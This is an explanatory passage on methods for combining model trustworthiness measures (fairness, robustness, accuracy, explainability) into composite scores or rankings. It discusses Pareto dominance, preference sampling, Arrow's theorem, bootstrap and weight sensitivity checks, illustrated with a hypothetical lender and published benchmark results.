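*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) presents a working tool that combines 23 measures into four "pillars": fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. Fixed thresholds convert each measure into a mark from 1 to 5. A weighted average of the marks gives each pillar's score, and the average of the four pillar scores is the overall trust score. Huertas Celdran and colleagues let users change the thresholds and weights because they recognise that some of the defaults may be arbitrary.

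They tried the tool on two classifiers that detect cyberattacks on small networked devices.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Explainability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Overall, out of 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Huertas Celdran and colleagues conclude that the first classifier is more trustworthy, despite its lower accuracy. Accuracy has no pillar of its own, but it affects the total indirectly through measures such as overfitting, which they count as part of fairness. Overfitting is the gap between accuracy on the training data and on the test data.

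More than half of the difference in the overall score comes from accountability. The first classifier earned 5 marks for using 80% of its data for training and 20% for testing, while the second earned 2 for a 90/10 split. The first also had standardised training data, which earned it 4 marks to the second's 1. If the five accountability measures have equal weight, these two differences explain the entire 1.2-point gap in accountability. A larger test set makes the reported accuracy more precise, but it is odd that it also raises the classifier's trust score.

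The two classifiers' fairness scores aren't comparable because they average different measures. For the first classifier, the tool averaged three: underfitting, overfitting and the balance of classes in the training data. For the second, it averaged those three plus two comparisons between groups. The tool only computes group comparisons when a user has named a protected group, so the first classifier's fairness score of 2.8 doesn't measure how it treats any group. A developer could avoid a bad mark by not naming a protected group. Another screenshot in the same paper shows the second classifier with an overall score of 2.3 and a fairness score of 2.0 averaged over four measures.

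The difference in accuracy is weak evidence too. The two test sets had 888 and 391 cases, so a gap of two percentage points is about what chance alone would produce. The example doesn't establish that either classifier is better, but it shows that a composite score needs a rule for missing measures. The safest rule is not to compare models scored on different measures.

### Scores from expert ratings

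Some properties are hard to measure with a test set, so one approach is to ask experts. In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues propose the FRIES score, which stands for fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. They adapted it from a method engineers use to rank possible faults in a product.

For each of the five aspects, a rater picks one to three risks from a list. The rater then marks each risk from 0 to 10 on how unlikely it is, how little harm it would do, and how likely somebody is to detect it. The risk's score is the geometric mean of these three marks (the cube root of their product). The aspect's score is the average over its risks, and the overall score is a weighted arithmetic mean of the five aspects.

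The cube root spreads out the scores. Rutinowski and colleagues calculate that if the marks were random, 92% of the scores would be 4.5 or lower without the cube root, and 45% would be with it.

*The FRIES Trust Score*, from the Lamarr Institute, uses the example of a model that selects job applicants. The risk that user input leads to biased decisions is marked 9, 5 and 8, so the fairness score is the cube root of their product, or 7.1. The other scores are 5.2 for robustness, 6.9 for integrity, 6.0 for explainability and 5.5 for safety. With equal weights the overall score would be 6.14, but the Lamarr Institute gives 6.24, presumably using weights that it doesn't state.

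The FRIES score limits how far high marks can make up for low ones within a risk, but not between aspects. To keep the average from hiding a fatal flaw, Rutinowski and colleagues add a veto. A mark of 0 means that nobody should trust the model, and according to the Lamarr Institute it sets the overall score to 0. But the algorithm in the paper sets only the affected aspect to 0. If the hiring model got a 0 for fairness, that algorithm would still give it 4.7 out of 10 with equal weights, so it is worth checking which rule the scoring software follows.

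Ten machine learning researchers tried the method on three models and three datasets. One of the datasets was DukeMTMC, a set of videos of pedestrians that its makers had withdrawn because the people in it hadn't known about the recording or its publication. DukeMTMC's average score was 3.12, almost the same as the 3.19 for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. But the raters agreed most closely about GPT-3 and least about DukeMTMC, to which some gave 0 and two gave 5. Their scores for the safety of YOLO, a program that finds objects in pictures, covered nearly the whole scale. Several raters said they found it hard to tell a 4 from a 5.

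The FRIES score is therefore closer to a structured opinion than to a measurement. It can include matters such as consent, which none of the lender's four scores covers. But two lenders with identical test results could get quite different FRIES scores if they asked different people.

### A common scale built from rankings

Rank-graduation measures are meant to avoid the problem of combining scores on different scales. They define accuracy, robustness and explainability with the same kind of comparison between rankings, always on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores don't need to be normalised afterwards. Atif and Giudici see this common mathematical structure as the main advantage over a collection of indicators that can't be compared.

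The accuracy measure is how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals the AUC, as *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) points out. The robustness measure compares the order of the predictions before and after a change to the inputs, and the explainability measure compares the order before and after input features are removed.

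The composite that Sokolov and colleagues study, which they call a compliance score, uses a whole curve for each property:

1. For accuracy, the tester ranks the cases by predicted score, divides them into segments and takes away one segment's contribution at a time.
2. For explainability, the tester removes more and more features.
3. For robustness, the tester exchanges high and low values of each feature, in a growing share of the cases.
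4. The tester then combines every point on the accuracy curve with every point on the other two, using one of the means above, and averages all the results.

On a well-known German credit dataset with 20 features, each curve has 21 points, which gives 21³ = 9,261 combinations. Sokolov and colleagues scored two models this way on 300 test cases.

| Formula | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
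| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 | 0.672 |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 | 0.601 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.699 | 0.721 |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 | 0.415 |

The random forest ranks first under all four formulas here, but the choice of formula would affect which classifiers pass a fixed threshold. If a regulator required a score of at least 0.60, the logistic regression would pass with the arithmetic and quadratic means and fail with the other two.

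The decision to use curves matters more. Elsewhere in the paper, Sokolov and colleagues take the geometric mean of the three plain measures, without curves and with random noise instead of exchanged values. On the same 300 cases, the logistic regression then scores 0.913 and the random forest 0.906. Both scores are far higher than the 0.535 and 0.601 in the table. The order is also reversed, although the gap is well within the margin of error. A model with a compliance score of 0.6 may therefore be good or bad, depending on how harsh the test was.

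A shared formula makes the measures easier to combine, but it doesn't make them equally important. There is no mathematical reason to give equal weight to how well a model withstands losing half its features and how well it withstands having the top and bottom quarter of each feature's values exchanged. The composite also has no fairness component, which is a serious omission for lending. Atif and Giudici's fairness measure, which belongs to the same family, could fill the gap.

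### Double counting

Adding a measure to a composite can make it look more thorough even if the measure only repeats what the other scores already cover. Suppose the lender adds a fifth score, robust accuracy, which is 0.329 for model A, 0.516 for B and 0.410 for C. Robust accuracy is accuracy times resilience, so it adds no new information. But the arithmetic means become 0.702, 0.735 and 0.706, and model A falls from first place to last.

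Albzour and Lam's composite counts nearly the same thing twice. Two of its eight measures are accuracy and macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the five cell types. Together they carry a quarter of the weight, but they agree to three decimal places for eight of the nine networks and differ by 0.001 for the other. When Albzour and Lam repeated the ranking with each measure left out in turn, removing either of these two moved the DenseNet121 network from fourth place to third. The top two stayed the same whichever measure they removed, so the double counting only mattered where the models were close.

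Two measures that agree on one dataset may still measure different things. Accuracy and F1 barely differ on the cell images because each type of cell makes up about a fifth of them. In the lender's fraud screening, the useful detector had an accuracy of 0.978 but an F1 of 0.421. A tester therefore has to check whether measures overlap on the data at hand, and whether one follows from others by definition, as robust accuracy does.

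Several measures can share a flaw as well as measure the same thing. Albzour and Lam adjusted their models' probabilities partly using results from the same images they then tested the models on. They warn that four measures are therefore only exploratory and probably too favourable: the calibration error, its value for the worst class, the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) and the log loss. These four make up half the weight of the composite, which Albzour and Lam acknowledge has the same problem. A reader who saw only the leading network's final score of 0.939 would not know about this weakness.

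### When a single number is worth having

The lender has to choose a model, so it must weigh the scores against each other with or without a formula. If it picks model A by looking at the table of twelve scores, nobody can check how it weighed resilience against the rest. A formula makes the weighing visible, and fixing the formula before seeing any results stops the lender from picking whichever measure favours the model it already likes. A developer who wants software to search through thousands of settings also needs a single quantity for the software to maximise.

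A composite can also distinguish between models that score similarly on one measure. Eight of Albzour and Lam's nine networks had accuracies between 0.968 and 0.982, but they differed more in how confident they were when wrong. This difference matters if a laboratory sends uncertain cases to a specialist.

But a composite doesn't show the lender what to repair. If model A's resilience fell from 0.35 to 0.30 while its parity score rose from 0.92 to 0.97, its arithmetic mean would stay at 0.795, even though the applicants and the fraud department would both notice a change. The lender should therefore always report the separate scores next to the composite, along with the weights, end points and formula.

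The most defensible single number measures something real, such as the share of all decisions that will be right. The lender could calculate this by estimating how many applicants will attack, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B. If 10% attack within the 5% budget, the share is 0.879 for model A, 0.826 for B, 0.779 for C and 0.58 for the model that approves everyone. The weight on resilience then comes from the estimated attack rate, which the lender can check against its fraud records and correct. This number leaves out reliability, which the lender could add in the same way if it knew how often applicants make mistakes on the form. It also leaves out fairness, because there is no agreed number of correct decisions that makes up for treating one group worse. The lender would have to set a separate limit for fairness, and a minimum parity score of 0.90 would rule out model B.

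## Ranking models without a fixed formula

The lender can also compare its models without the fixed formula and weights of a composite score. It can rule out any model that another model beats on every measure, try thousands of weightings instead of one, or count the measures on which one model beats another. These methods need fewer assumptions, but some leave models unranked, and with others the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison.

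### Dominance and the Pareto set

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Models B and C both dominate model D, the deliberately bad one from the last section, so the lender can drop D however it weights the measures.

None of the other three models dominates another. Model A beats B on accuracy, parity and reliability but loses on resilience. A beats C on accuracy and reliability but loses on parity and resilience. B beats C on everything except parity. A, B and C therefore make up the Pareto set, which contains the models that no other model dominates. The lender has narrowed its list from four models to three but still has to pick one.

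Dominance doesn't depend on the size of the differences. Model A scores at least 0.44 higher than D on three measures but doesn't dominate it, because D's resilience is 0.05 higher.

One strong score can be enough to keep a model in the Pareto set, so the set tends to grow as the tester adds measures. Steinle applied dominance to published scores for language models from 2023 and 2024, which are long out of date but still show how the method behaves. In the TrustLLM test suite, 11 of 21 models were in the Pareto set on six measures, and in another suite, DecodingTrust, 7 of 8 were in the set on eight measures. When Steinle also applied dominance to the 31 narrower measures that TrustLLM combines into its six, all 21 models stayed in the set.

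The model that approves everyone also stays in the Pareto set, because no real model matches its perfect scores on three measures. The lender therefore still needs the accuracy floor from the last section.

### Preference sampling

To get from a shortlist to a ranking, Steinle proposes preference sampling:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Compute every model's weighted average and record which model wins.
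3. Repeat this many thousands of times. A model's score is the share of draws that it won.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each measure. If all the parameters are 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely. A measure's average weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and larger parameters keep the weights drawn closer to those averages. If someone is fairly confident that the first of three measures matters most, Steinle suggests parameters of 5, 3 and 3, which give average weights of 45%, 27% and 27%.

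With all four of the lender's parameters at 1, model A ranks first under 49.8% of weightings, B under 34.7% and C under 15.5%. These percentages are easier to interpret than the plain averages of 0.795, 0.790 and 0.780 because they show how wide a range of weightings could lead reasonable people to prefer each model.

The percentages depend on the parameters, so they are not the chance that a model is best. If the lender raises the parameter for resilience from 1 to 2, the average weight of resilience goes from 25% to 40%, and model A beats B under only 29% of weightings, compared with 60% before. The leader also changed with TrustLLM. With equal parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first most often, in 44.8% of the draws. When Steinle raised the parameter for privacy from 1 to 2, Meta's Llama 2 ranked first most often, in 44.0%.

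Adding model D does not change these results, because a dominated model never wins. This is an improvement on min-max normalisation, under which D pushed A from first place to third. However, adding a copy of a good model does change the results. If a supplier enters an exact copy of model A and a tie counts as half a win for each, the two copies win 24.9% each and B takes first place with 34.7%. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took wins from GPT-4 in this way on DecodingTrust.

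Preference sampling resembles an election in which each weighting counts as one vote for the model it ranks first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows how such elections can go wrong. Suppose 34% of voters rank three candidates in the order X, Y, Z, 33% in the order Y, Z, X, and 33% in the order Z, Y, X. X wins with 34% of the votes, although 66% of voters prefer Y to X and 67% prefer Y to Z. The lender can avoid the problem with copies by comparing models in pairs instead. Model A beats B under 60% of weightings and C under 62%, however many copies of A there are.

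Counting only wins also ignores how close the runner-up came. Under one weighting that favoured robustness, GPT-4 scored 71.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 71.8, but GPT-4 got full credit for the win. More information is lost when a tester uses the method at two levels, as Steinle did with TrustLLM. Baidu's ERNIE came second of the 21 models on average scores but won 0.0% of the draws under preference sampling. Its robustness score had already fallen from 72.7 to 0.0 at the lower level because it never came first. Open-Assistant, 17th on average scores, won 9.8% of the draws. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often come second.

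Preference sampling needs the accuracy floor too. With equal parameters, the model that approves everyone beats model A under 73% of weightings.

### Models that no weighted average can select

In 100 million draws, only 5 of the 11 models in TrustLLM's Pareto set and 4 of the 7 in DecodingTrust's ever won. An example with two measures proves that a model can be in the Pareto set and never win, however many draws are made. Steinle assumes that every model in the set would eventually win, and so finds the result surprising.

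Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another, so all three are in the Pareto set. If the first measure has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the weighted averages are

$$w, \qquad 1-w, \qquad 0.45\,w + 0.45\,(1-w) = 0.45$$

The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the balanced model loses under every weighting. If it had scored (0.55, 0.55), it would win for $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

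The same reasoning works for any number of measures. For any weights, the point halfway between two models has a weighted average halfway between theirs, so at least one of the two models scores as well as that point or better. If the halfway point beats a third model on every measure, the third model can never rank first. The same is true if an uneven mix of two or more models beats it on every measure.

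DecodingTrust includes a real example, Vicuna. It is in the Pareto set because GPT-3.5 is worse on privacy and fairness and Llama 2 is worse on three other measures. But the average of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's scores is better than Vicuna's score on all eight measures.

| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Halfway point | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 28.0 |
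| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 81.0 |
| Resistance to attack | 56.7 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 52.2 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 59.1 |
| Misleading demonstrations | 81.3 | 55.5 | 68.4 | 58.0 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 97.4 | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 40.6 | 63.5 | 48.2 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 85.5 |

Some other models can rank first but hardly ever do. RedPajama beats Llama 2 only on misleading demonstrations, by 3 points, and trails it by 62 on toxicity. It can rank first only if toxicity has less than a twentieth of the weight of misleading demonstrations, and its deficits on other measures restrict the possible weightings further. More draws might eventually produce such a weighting, but no weighting would put Vicuna first.

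Steinle concludes that people shouldn't consider models that never win trustworthy, since almost nobody would prefer them. That is true only if people judge models by a weighted average of their scores. Somebody who needs a reasonable score on both measures would choose (0.45, 0.45) over (1, 0), and the first pair also has the higher geometric mean and the higher minimum. This argument doesn't support Vicuna, because its lowest score, 28.0, is well below the lowest scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

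### Average ranks

Another approach uses only the order of the models on each measure and ignores the size of the scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the models are the candidates and the tests are the voters. For the lender, each of the four measures gives one ranking.

| | Accuracy | Parity | Reliability | Resilience | Average rank |
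|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

Model A ranks first. The lender doesn't have to normalise anything, and stretching one of the scales can't change the result. But a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.25.

Average ranks don't prevent rank reversal either. If D joins the comparison, it comes last on accuracy, parity and reliability but third on resilience, which moves A down to fourth. A's average rank becomes 2.00, the same as B's. A second bad model like D would move A down to fifth on resilience and put B ahead.

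Many benchmarks for language models use the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. It produces the same order as average ranks, so it has the same fault. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models and nine tests. The first model beats the second on six tests and the third on four, so it has 10 wins. The second model also has 10, and the third has 7. When a fourth model is added, the second model beats it on all nine tests and the first beats it on only six. The second model now leads the first by 19 wins to 16, even though the first three models are still in the same order on every test. (Zhang and Hardt count 17 wins for the first model, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

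### Majority voting and cycles

The lender can compare each pair of models separately, so that the other models don't affect the result. The model that is better on more measures wins the pair.

This can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the lender uses only accuracy, resilience and parity. On accuracy the order is A, B, C, on resilience it is B, C, A, and on parity it is C, A, B. Then

- A beats B on accuracy and parity.
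- B beats C on accuracy and resilience.
- C beats A on resilience and parity.

Each model loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so none can come first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same three orders to explain it.

A cycle also lets whoever sets the order of the comparisons choose the winner. If the lender compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

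Adding reliability, on which the order is A, B, C, breaks the cycle. A now beats B and B beats C, each by three to one, but A and C tie at two each. The lender could reasonably choose A, which doesn't lose to either of the other models, but it still couldn't publish a consistent order of all three.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that these difficulties affect every method that uses only rankings. His theorem concerns voters and social choices, but it applies equally to measures and models. It lists five conditions that a good rule ought to meet:

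- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings on the measures.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a complete ranking of the models, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If one model is better than another on every measure, it also ranks higher overall.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single measure whose order always decides the overall order, whatever the other measures show.
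- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each measure, not on where any other model ranks.

With three or more models and at least two measures, no rule meets all five. The methods so far each break at least one.

| Method | Condition it breaks | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Independence | Adding D removes A's lead over B |
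| Majority vote on each pair | Social ordering | A, B and C form a cycle on three measures |
| Dominance | Social ordering | A, B and C stay unranked |
| Accuracy, with other scores only breaking ties | Non-dictatorship | A wins however low its resilience is |

A simple version of the theorem takes a few lines to prove. Suppose there are three measures and three models, and the rule treats all measures alike and all models alike. Independence then means that the order of two models can depend only on how many measures each one wins. The question is how the rule orders two models when one wins two measures and the other wins one.

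1. If the model with two wins ranks higher, accuracy, resilience and parity produce the lender's cycle.
2. If the model with one win ranks higher, they produce the same cycle in reverse.
3. If the two models tie, consider measures that rank three models X, Z, Y, then Y, X, Z, then X, Y, Z. X and Y split the measures two to one, so they tie. So do Y and Z. In a consistent ranking, X and Z would then have to tie as well. But X is above Z on every measure, so it must rank higher.

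Each of the three answers breaks a condition. Arrow's full theorem doesn't assume that the measures are treated equally, so giving accuracy more votes than the others doesn't help either.

### Rankings that avoid cycles

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out that real measures don't produce every combination, and look for patterns in the rankings that allow majority voting to work.

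Gordienko and colleagues first show how often comparisons between models form cycles, mainly using the results of 22 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity, then added one more model. This changed the order of at least two of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5.

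The figure of 51 can make cycles seem more common than they are in any one comparison, because a subject counted if a search through many sets of three measures and three models found at least one cycle. When the measures were fixed as accuracy, speed and brevity, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 combinations of subject and model set, or 81%.

Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking, the first two only when the number of measures is odd:

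- **Single-peaked rankings.** The tester can place the models along a line so that each measure has one best model and the others get worse with distance from it in either direction. Size might provide such a line, with speed best for the smallest model and accuracy best for a larger one.
- **Group-separable rankings.** However the tester narrows down the list, the remaining models split into two groups, and on every measure one whole group ranks above the other.
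- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

With only three models, the first two patterns are easy to check. The rankings are single-peaked if some model is never last, and group-separable if some model is never in the middle. Amartya Sen showed that majority voting is guaranteed to give a ranking if, in every set of three models, some model is never first, never in the middle or never last. On accuracy, resilience and parity, each of the lender's models comes first once, second once and third once, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If the lender replaced parity with reliability, B would never be last, and majority voting would give the order A, B, C. The choice of measures can therefore determine whether majority voting gives a ranking.

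Gordienko and colleagues tested how often these patterns occur in 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU. The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, group-separable for 34.7% and nearly identical for 13.2%. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations.

These shares are weak evidence about the lender's four scores, because they come from four measures of accuracy and two of efficiency. The accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so they naturally agree. With accuracy measures alone, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99.0% of the combinations. With one accuracy measure and both efficiency measures, they were single-peaked in 39.8% of individual cases, although majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 80.8%.

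A smaller test, closer to the lender's case, compared six classifiers on 63 datasets by accuracy, robustness to changes in the inputs and robustness to errors in the training labels. The rankings were single-peaked on only 7 datasets and group-separable on 11. Majority voting still gave a full ranking on 51 of the 63 datasets, and on 60 it found a classifier that beat all the others. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking, so the vote is still worth running when they are absent.

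Majority voting is less likely to produce a consistent ranking when there are more models. If three measures ranked three models at random, the result would be consistent 94% of the time, so a cycle like the lender's would be uncommon. With nine models ranked at random, the figure falls to 14%. On MMLU, majority voting over nine models was consistent 80% of the time, because real measures are related to one another.

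When the vote gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it, then choose within the group according to the purpose. In the lender's three-measure vote, that group excludes model D and leaves A, B and C, the same shortlist the lender got from dominance.

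### Using the size of the scores

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. Arrow defended this limit by arguing that nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite preference. A lender has more information than rankings, since it knows that A scores 0.08 higher than B on accuracy and 0.25 lower on resilience. Averaging the raw scores gives a complete ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and orders A and B independently of any other model.

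It meets these conditions only because it treats the four scales as comparable. Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, specifies which changes to the scales leave the information in the scores intact. If the tester may stretch and shift each scale separately, the impossibility returns, even if the tester knows the size of the scores. For example, if the lender multiplies every resilience score by 1.1, the order on resilience stays the same, but the average becomes 0.804 for model A and 0.805 for model B, so B overtakes A.

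Different formulas need different things to be comparable:

| Formula | Change that never affects the order | What the lender must justify |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Adding a constant to all scores on one measure | That a gain of 0.01 is worth the same on each measure, after weighting |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying all scores on one measure by a positive constant | Where zero lies on each measure |
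| Minimum | Stretching or shifting all the scales in the same way | That 0.60 on one measure is as good as 0.60 on another |

The lender can use the geometric mean without putting the scores in a common unit, but the ranking depends on where each score has its zero. Adding 0.4 to every resilience score, for example, would turn B's lead into a narrow lead for A. The lender therefore needs a reason for each choice of zero. For resilience, 0 is a good choice because it means that the attack overturns every correct decision. For accuracy, it may be better to measure from 0.58, as in the last section.

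Zhang and Hardt add that even when two tests use similar scales, one may be easier to improve on than the other, and an average then rewards work on the easier test. Suppose developers can raise reliability by 0.05 in an afternoon, while the same gain in resilience takes months. An equally weighted average rises by the same amount in either case.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily the order of models changes in real benchmarks. They define diversity as the amount of disagreement between the rankings on different tests. With $n$ tests and $m$ models,

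$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

To get $\Sigma$, the tester adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, squares the differences and adds them together. Diversity is 0 if all tests rank the models identically and 1 if every model ends up with the same total. The lender's totals are 7, 8 and 9, so $\Sigma$ is 2 and diversity is 0.94. Four unrelated rankings would give an average diversity of 0.75, though three models are too few to conclude much from the difference.

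To measure stability, Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing the order of the models on any single test. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models on a test but keeps their order. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then added whichever weaker models would most disturb that ranking.

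The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change reversed 12% of the pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54%.

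Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant, but they are often drastic for benchmarks that average scores. Replacing answers with random ones has the same effect as lowering a test's weight, and the search could replace up to about 99% of them, which cuts the weight to a hundredth. Many people would expect a ranking to change if one of its tests nearly disappeared. But even when each test had to keep at least half of its correct answers, the worst change to OpenLLM reversed 13% of the pairs and moved one model almost halfway across the ranking.

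A benchmark can be perfectly stable because its measures all capture the same thing. If the lender counted accuracy four times and ignored everything else, no reweighting or extra model could change the order of A, B and C, but the ranking would contain no information about fairness, noise or attacks. The lender chose four measures because they cover different things, so it has to expect the models' overall order to be sensitive to how it combines the measures.

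## Checking a ranking before acting on it

Model A has the highest plain average of the four scores, at 0.795, compared with 0.790 for model B and 0.780 for model C. Before acting on this ranking, the lender needs to know whether it would change with a different set of applicants or with other, equally reasonable scoring choices.

### Sampling error

For a share $p$ measured on $n$ people, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The parity score compares two shares, so the tester adds the two variances before taking the square root.

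| Model A | Score | Margin of error | People behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | ±0.015 | 1,000 |
| Parity | 0.92 | ±0.07 | 700 and 300 |
| Reliability | 0.97 | ±0.01 at most | 1,000 |
| Resilience | 0.35 | ±0.03 | 940 |
| Average of the four | 0.795 | ±0.02 | |

A's lead over B is 0.005, a quarter of the margin of error on A's average alone. Nearly four fifths of the variance in that average comes from parity, mainly because group 2 has only 300 people. Testing more applicants from group 2 is therefore the most efficient way to make the ranking more certain.

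Parity scores also tend to be too low on small test sets, because the formula counts a chance gap in either direction as unfairness. A model that approved both groups at the same rate in the long run would still show an average gap of about 2.7 percentage points on test sets of 1,000 applicants, giving it a score of about 0.97.

To see what sampling error does to the ranking, the lender can resample its own test set, a method called the bootstrap:

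1. Draw 1,000 applicants at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some applicants will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep everything about an applicant together: group, true label, all three models' decisions, the 20 noisy copies and the results of the attack.
3. Recompute all twelve scores and the three averages.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each model comes first. The middle 95% of the values of any score is its confidence interval.

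The lender doesn't have to rerun the models or the attack, since it already has the result for every applicant.

Each of the three averages has a standard error of about 0.01. If the models' errors were unrelated, A would come first in about 59% of the resampled test sets, B in 33% and C in 8%. The lender would need roughly 30,000 applicants for a lead of 0.005 to exceed the margin of error on the difference.

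In practice the models' errors are probably related, so every draw should use the same applicants for all three. A makes 60 errors and B makes 140. A's lead of 0.08 on accuracy has a margin of ±0.017 if B's errors include all 60 of A's, and ±0.027 if the two have no errors in common.

### Retraining with other random seeds

A model's scores also depend on the random starting value, or seed, used in training. Suppose the lender trains A and B five times each and tests every copy on the same applicants.

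| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Model B | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.791 |

A no longer leads. If the lender will use the exact copy of A that it tested, that copy's own scores still matter most. But if it plans to retrain every few months as new repayment records arrive, it is choosing a training method, and these runs give it no reason to prefer A's.

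### Changing the weights

Adding more applicants and training runs can't resolve questions about the scoring itself. Varying the weights is the natural first check because it needs no new tests. A ranks first under about half of all possible weightings, as the last section showed.

In *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, Baweja (2026) ran this check on ratings of simulated navigation system designs. The ratings combine seven categories of protection from a US government framework. Baweja scored seven designs under 2,000 random weightings in each of five conditions: normal operation, jamming, fake signals, rebroadcast signals and a combined attack.

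In normal operation, 22% of the weightings produced a different winner from the usual one. Under each attack, only about 1% did, because a design with several independent sources of position and time was then clearly the best. Pooling all five conditions gives 5.3%, which doesn't show that the choice of weights matters only in normal operation. A lender that repeats the check at several attack budgets should therefore report the results for each budget separately.

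When Baweja kept the weights close to equal, the pooled figure fell to 0.4%. The same restriction would hardly help the lender, because A and B are almost tied at equal weights. A would beat B in only about 63% of the weightings close to equal, compared with 60% of all weightings.

### Leaving out one measure at a time

The lender can then recompute the average with each measure left out in turn.

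| Measure left out | Model A | Model B | Model C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.780 | A |
| Accuracy | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.767 | B and C |
| Parity | 0.753 | 0.787 | 0.720 | B |
| Reliability | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.760 | C |
| Resilience | 0.943 | 0.853 | 0.873 | A |

A keeps its overall lead if the lender drops the measure on which A is worst, but loses it if the lender drops any one of the three on which A scores well.

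Some rankings barely change under this test. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 13 language models on nine measures of how well they use data tools to answer financial questions. They recalculated the ranking leaving out each measure in turn, then weighting each group of measures equally, and then using the median instead of the mean. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, never fell below 0.974. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so at most one pair changed places each time, and the top three were always the same models. Leaving out the measure of how few steps a model takes, for instance, swapped the fifth and sixth models, which were only 0.004 apart.

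The ranking is stable partly because the models differ so much, with overall scores from 0.41 to 0.79. The lender's three averages span 0.015.

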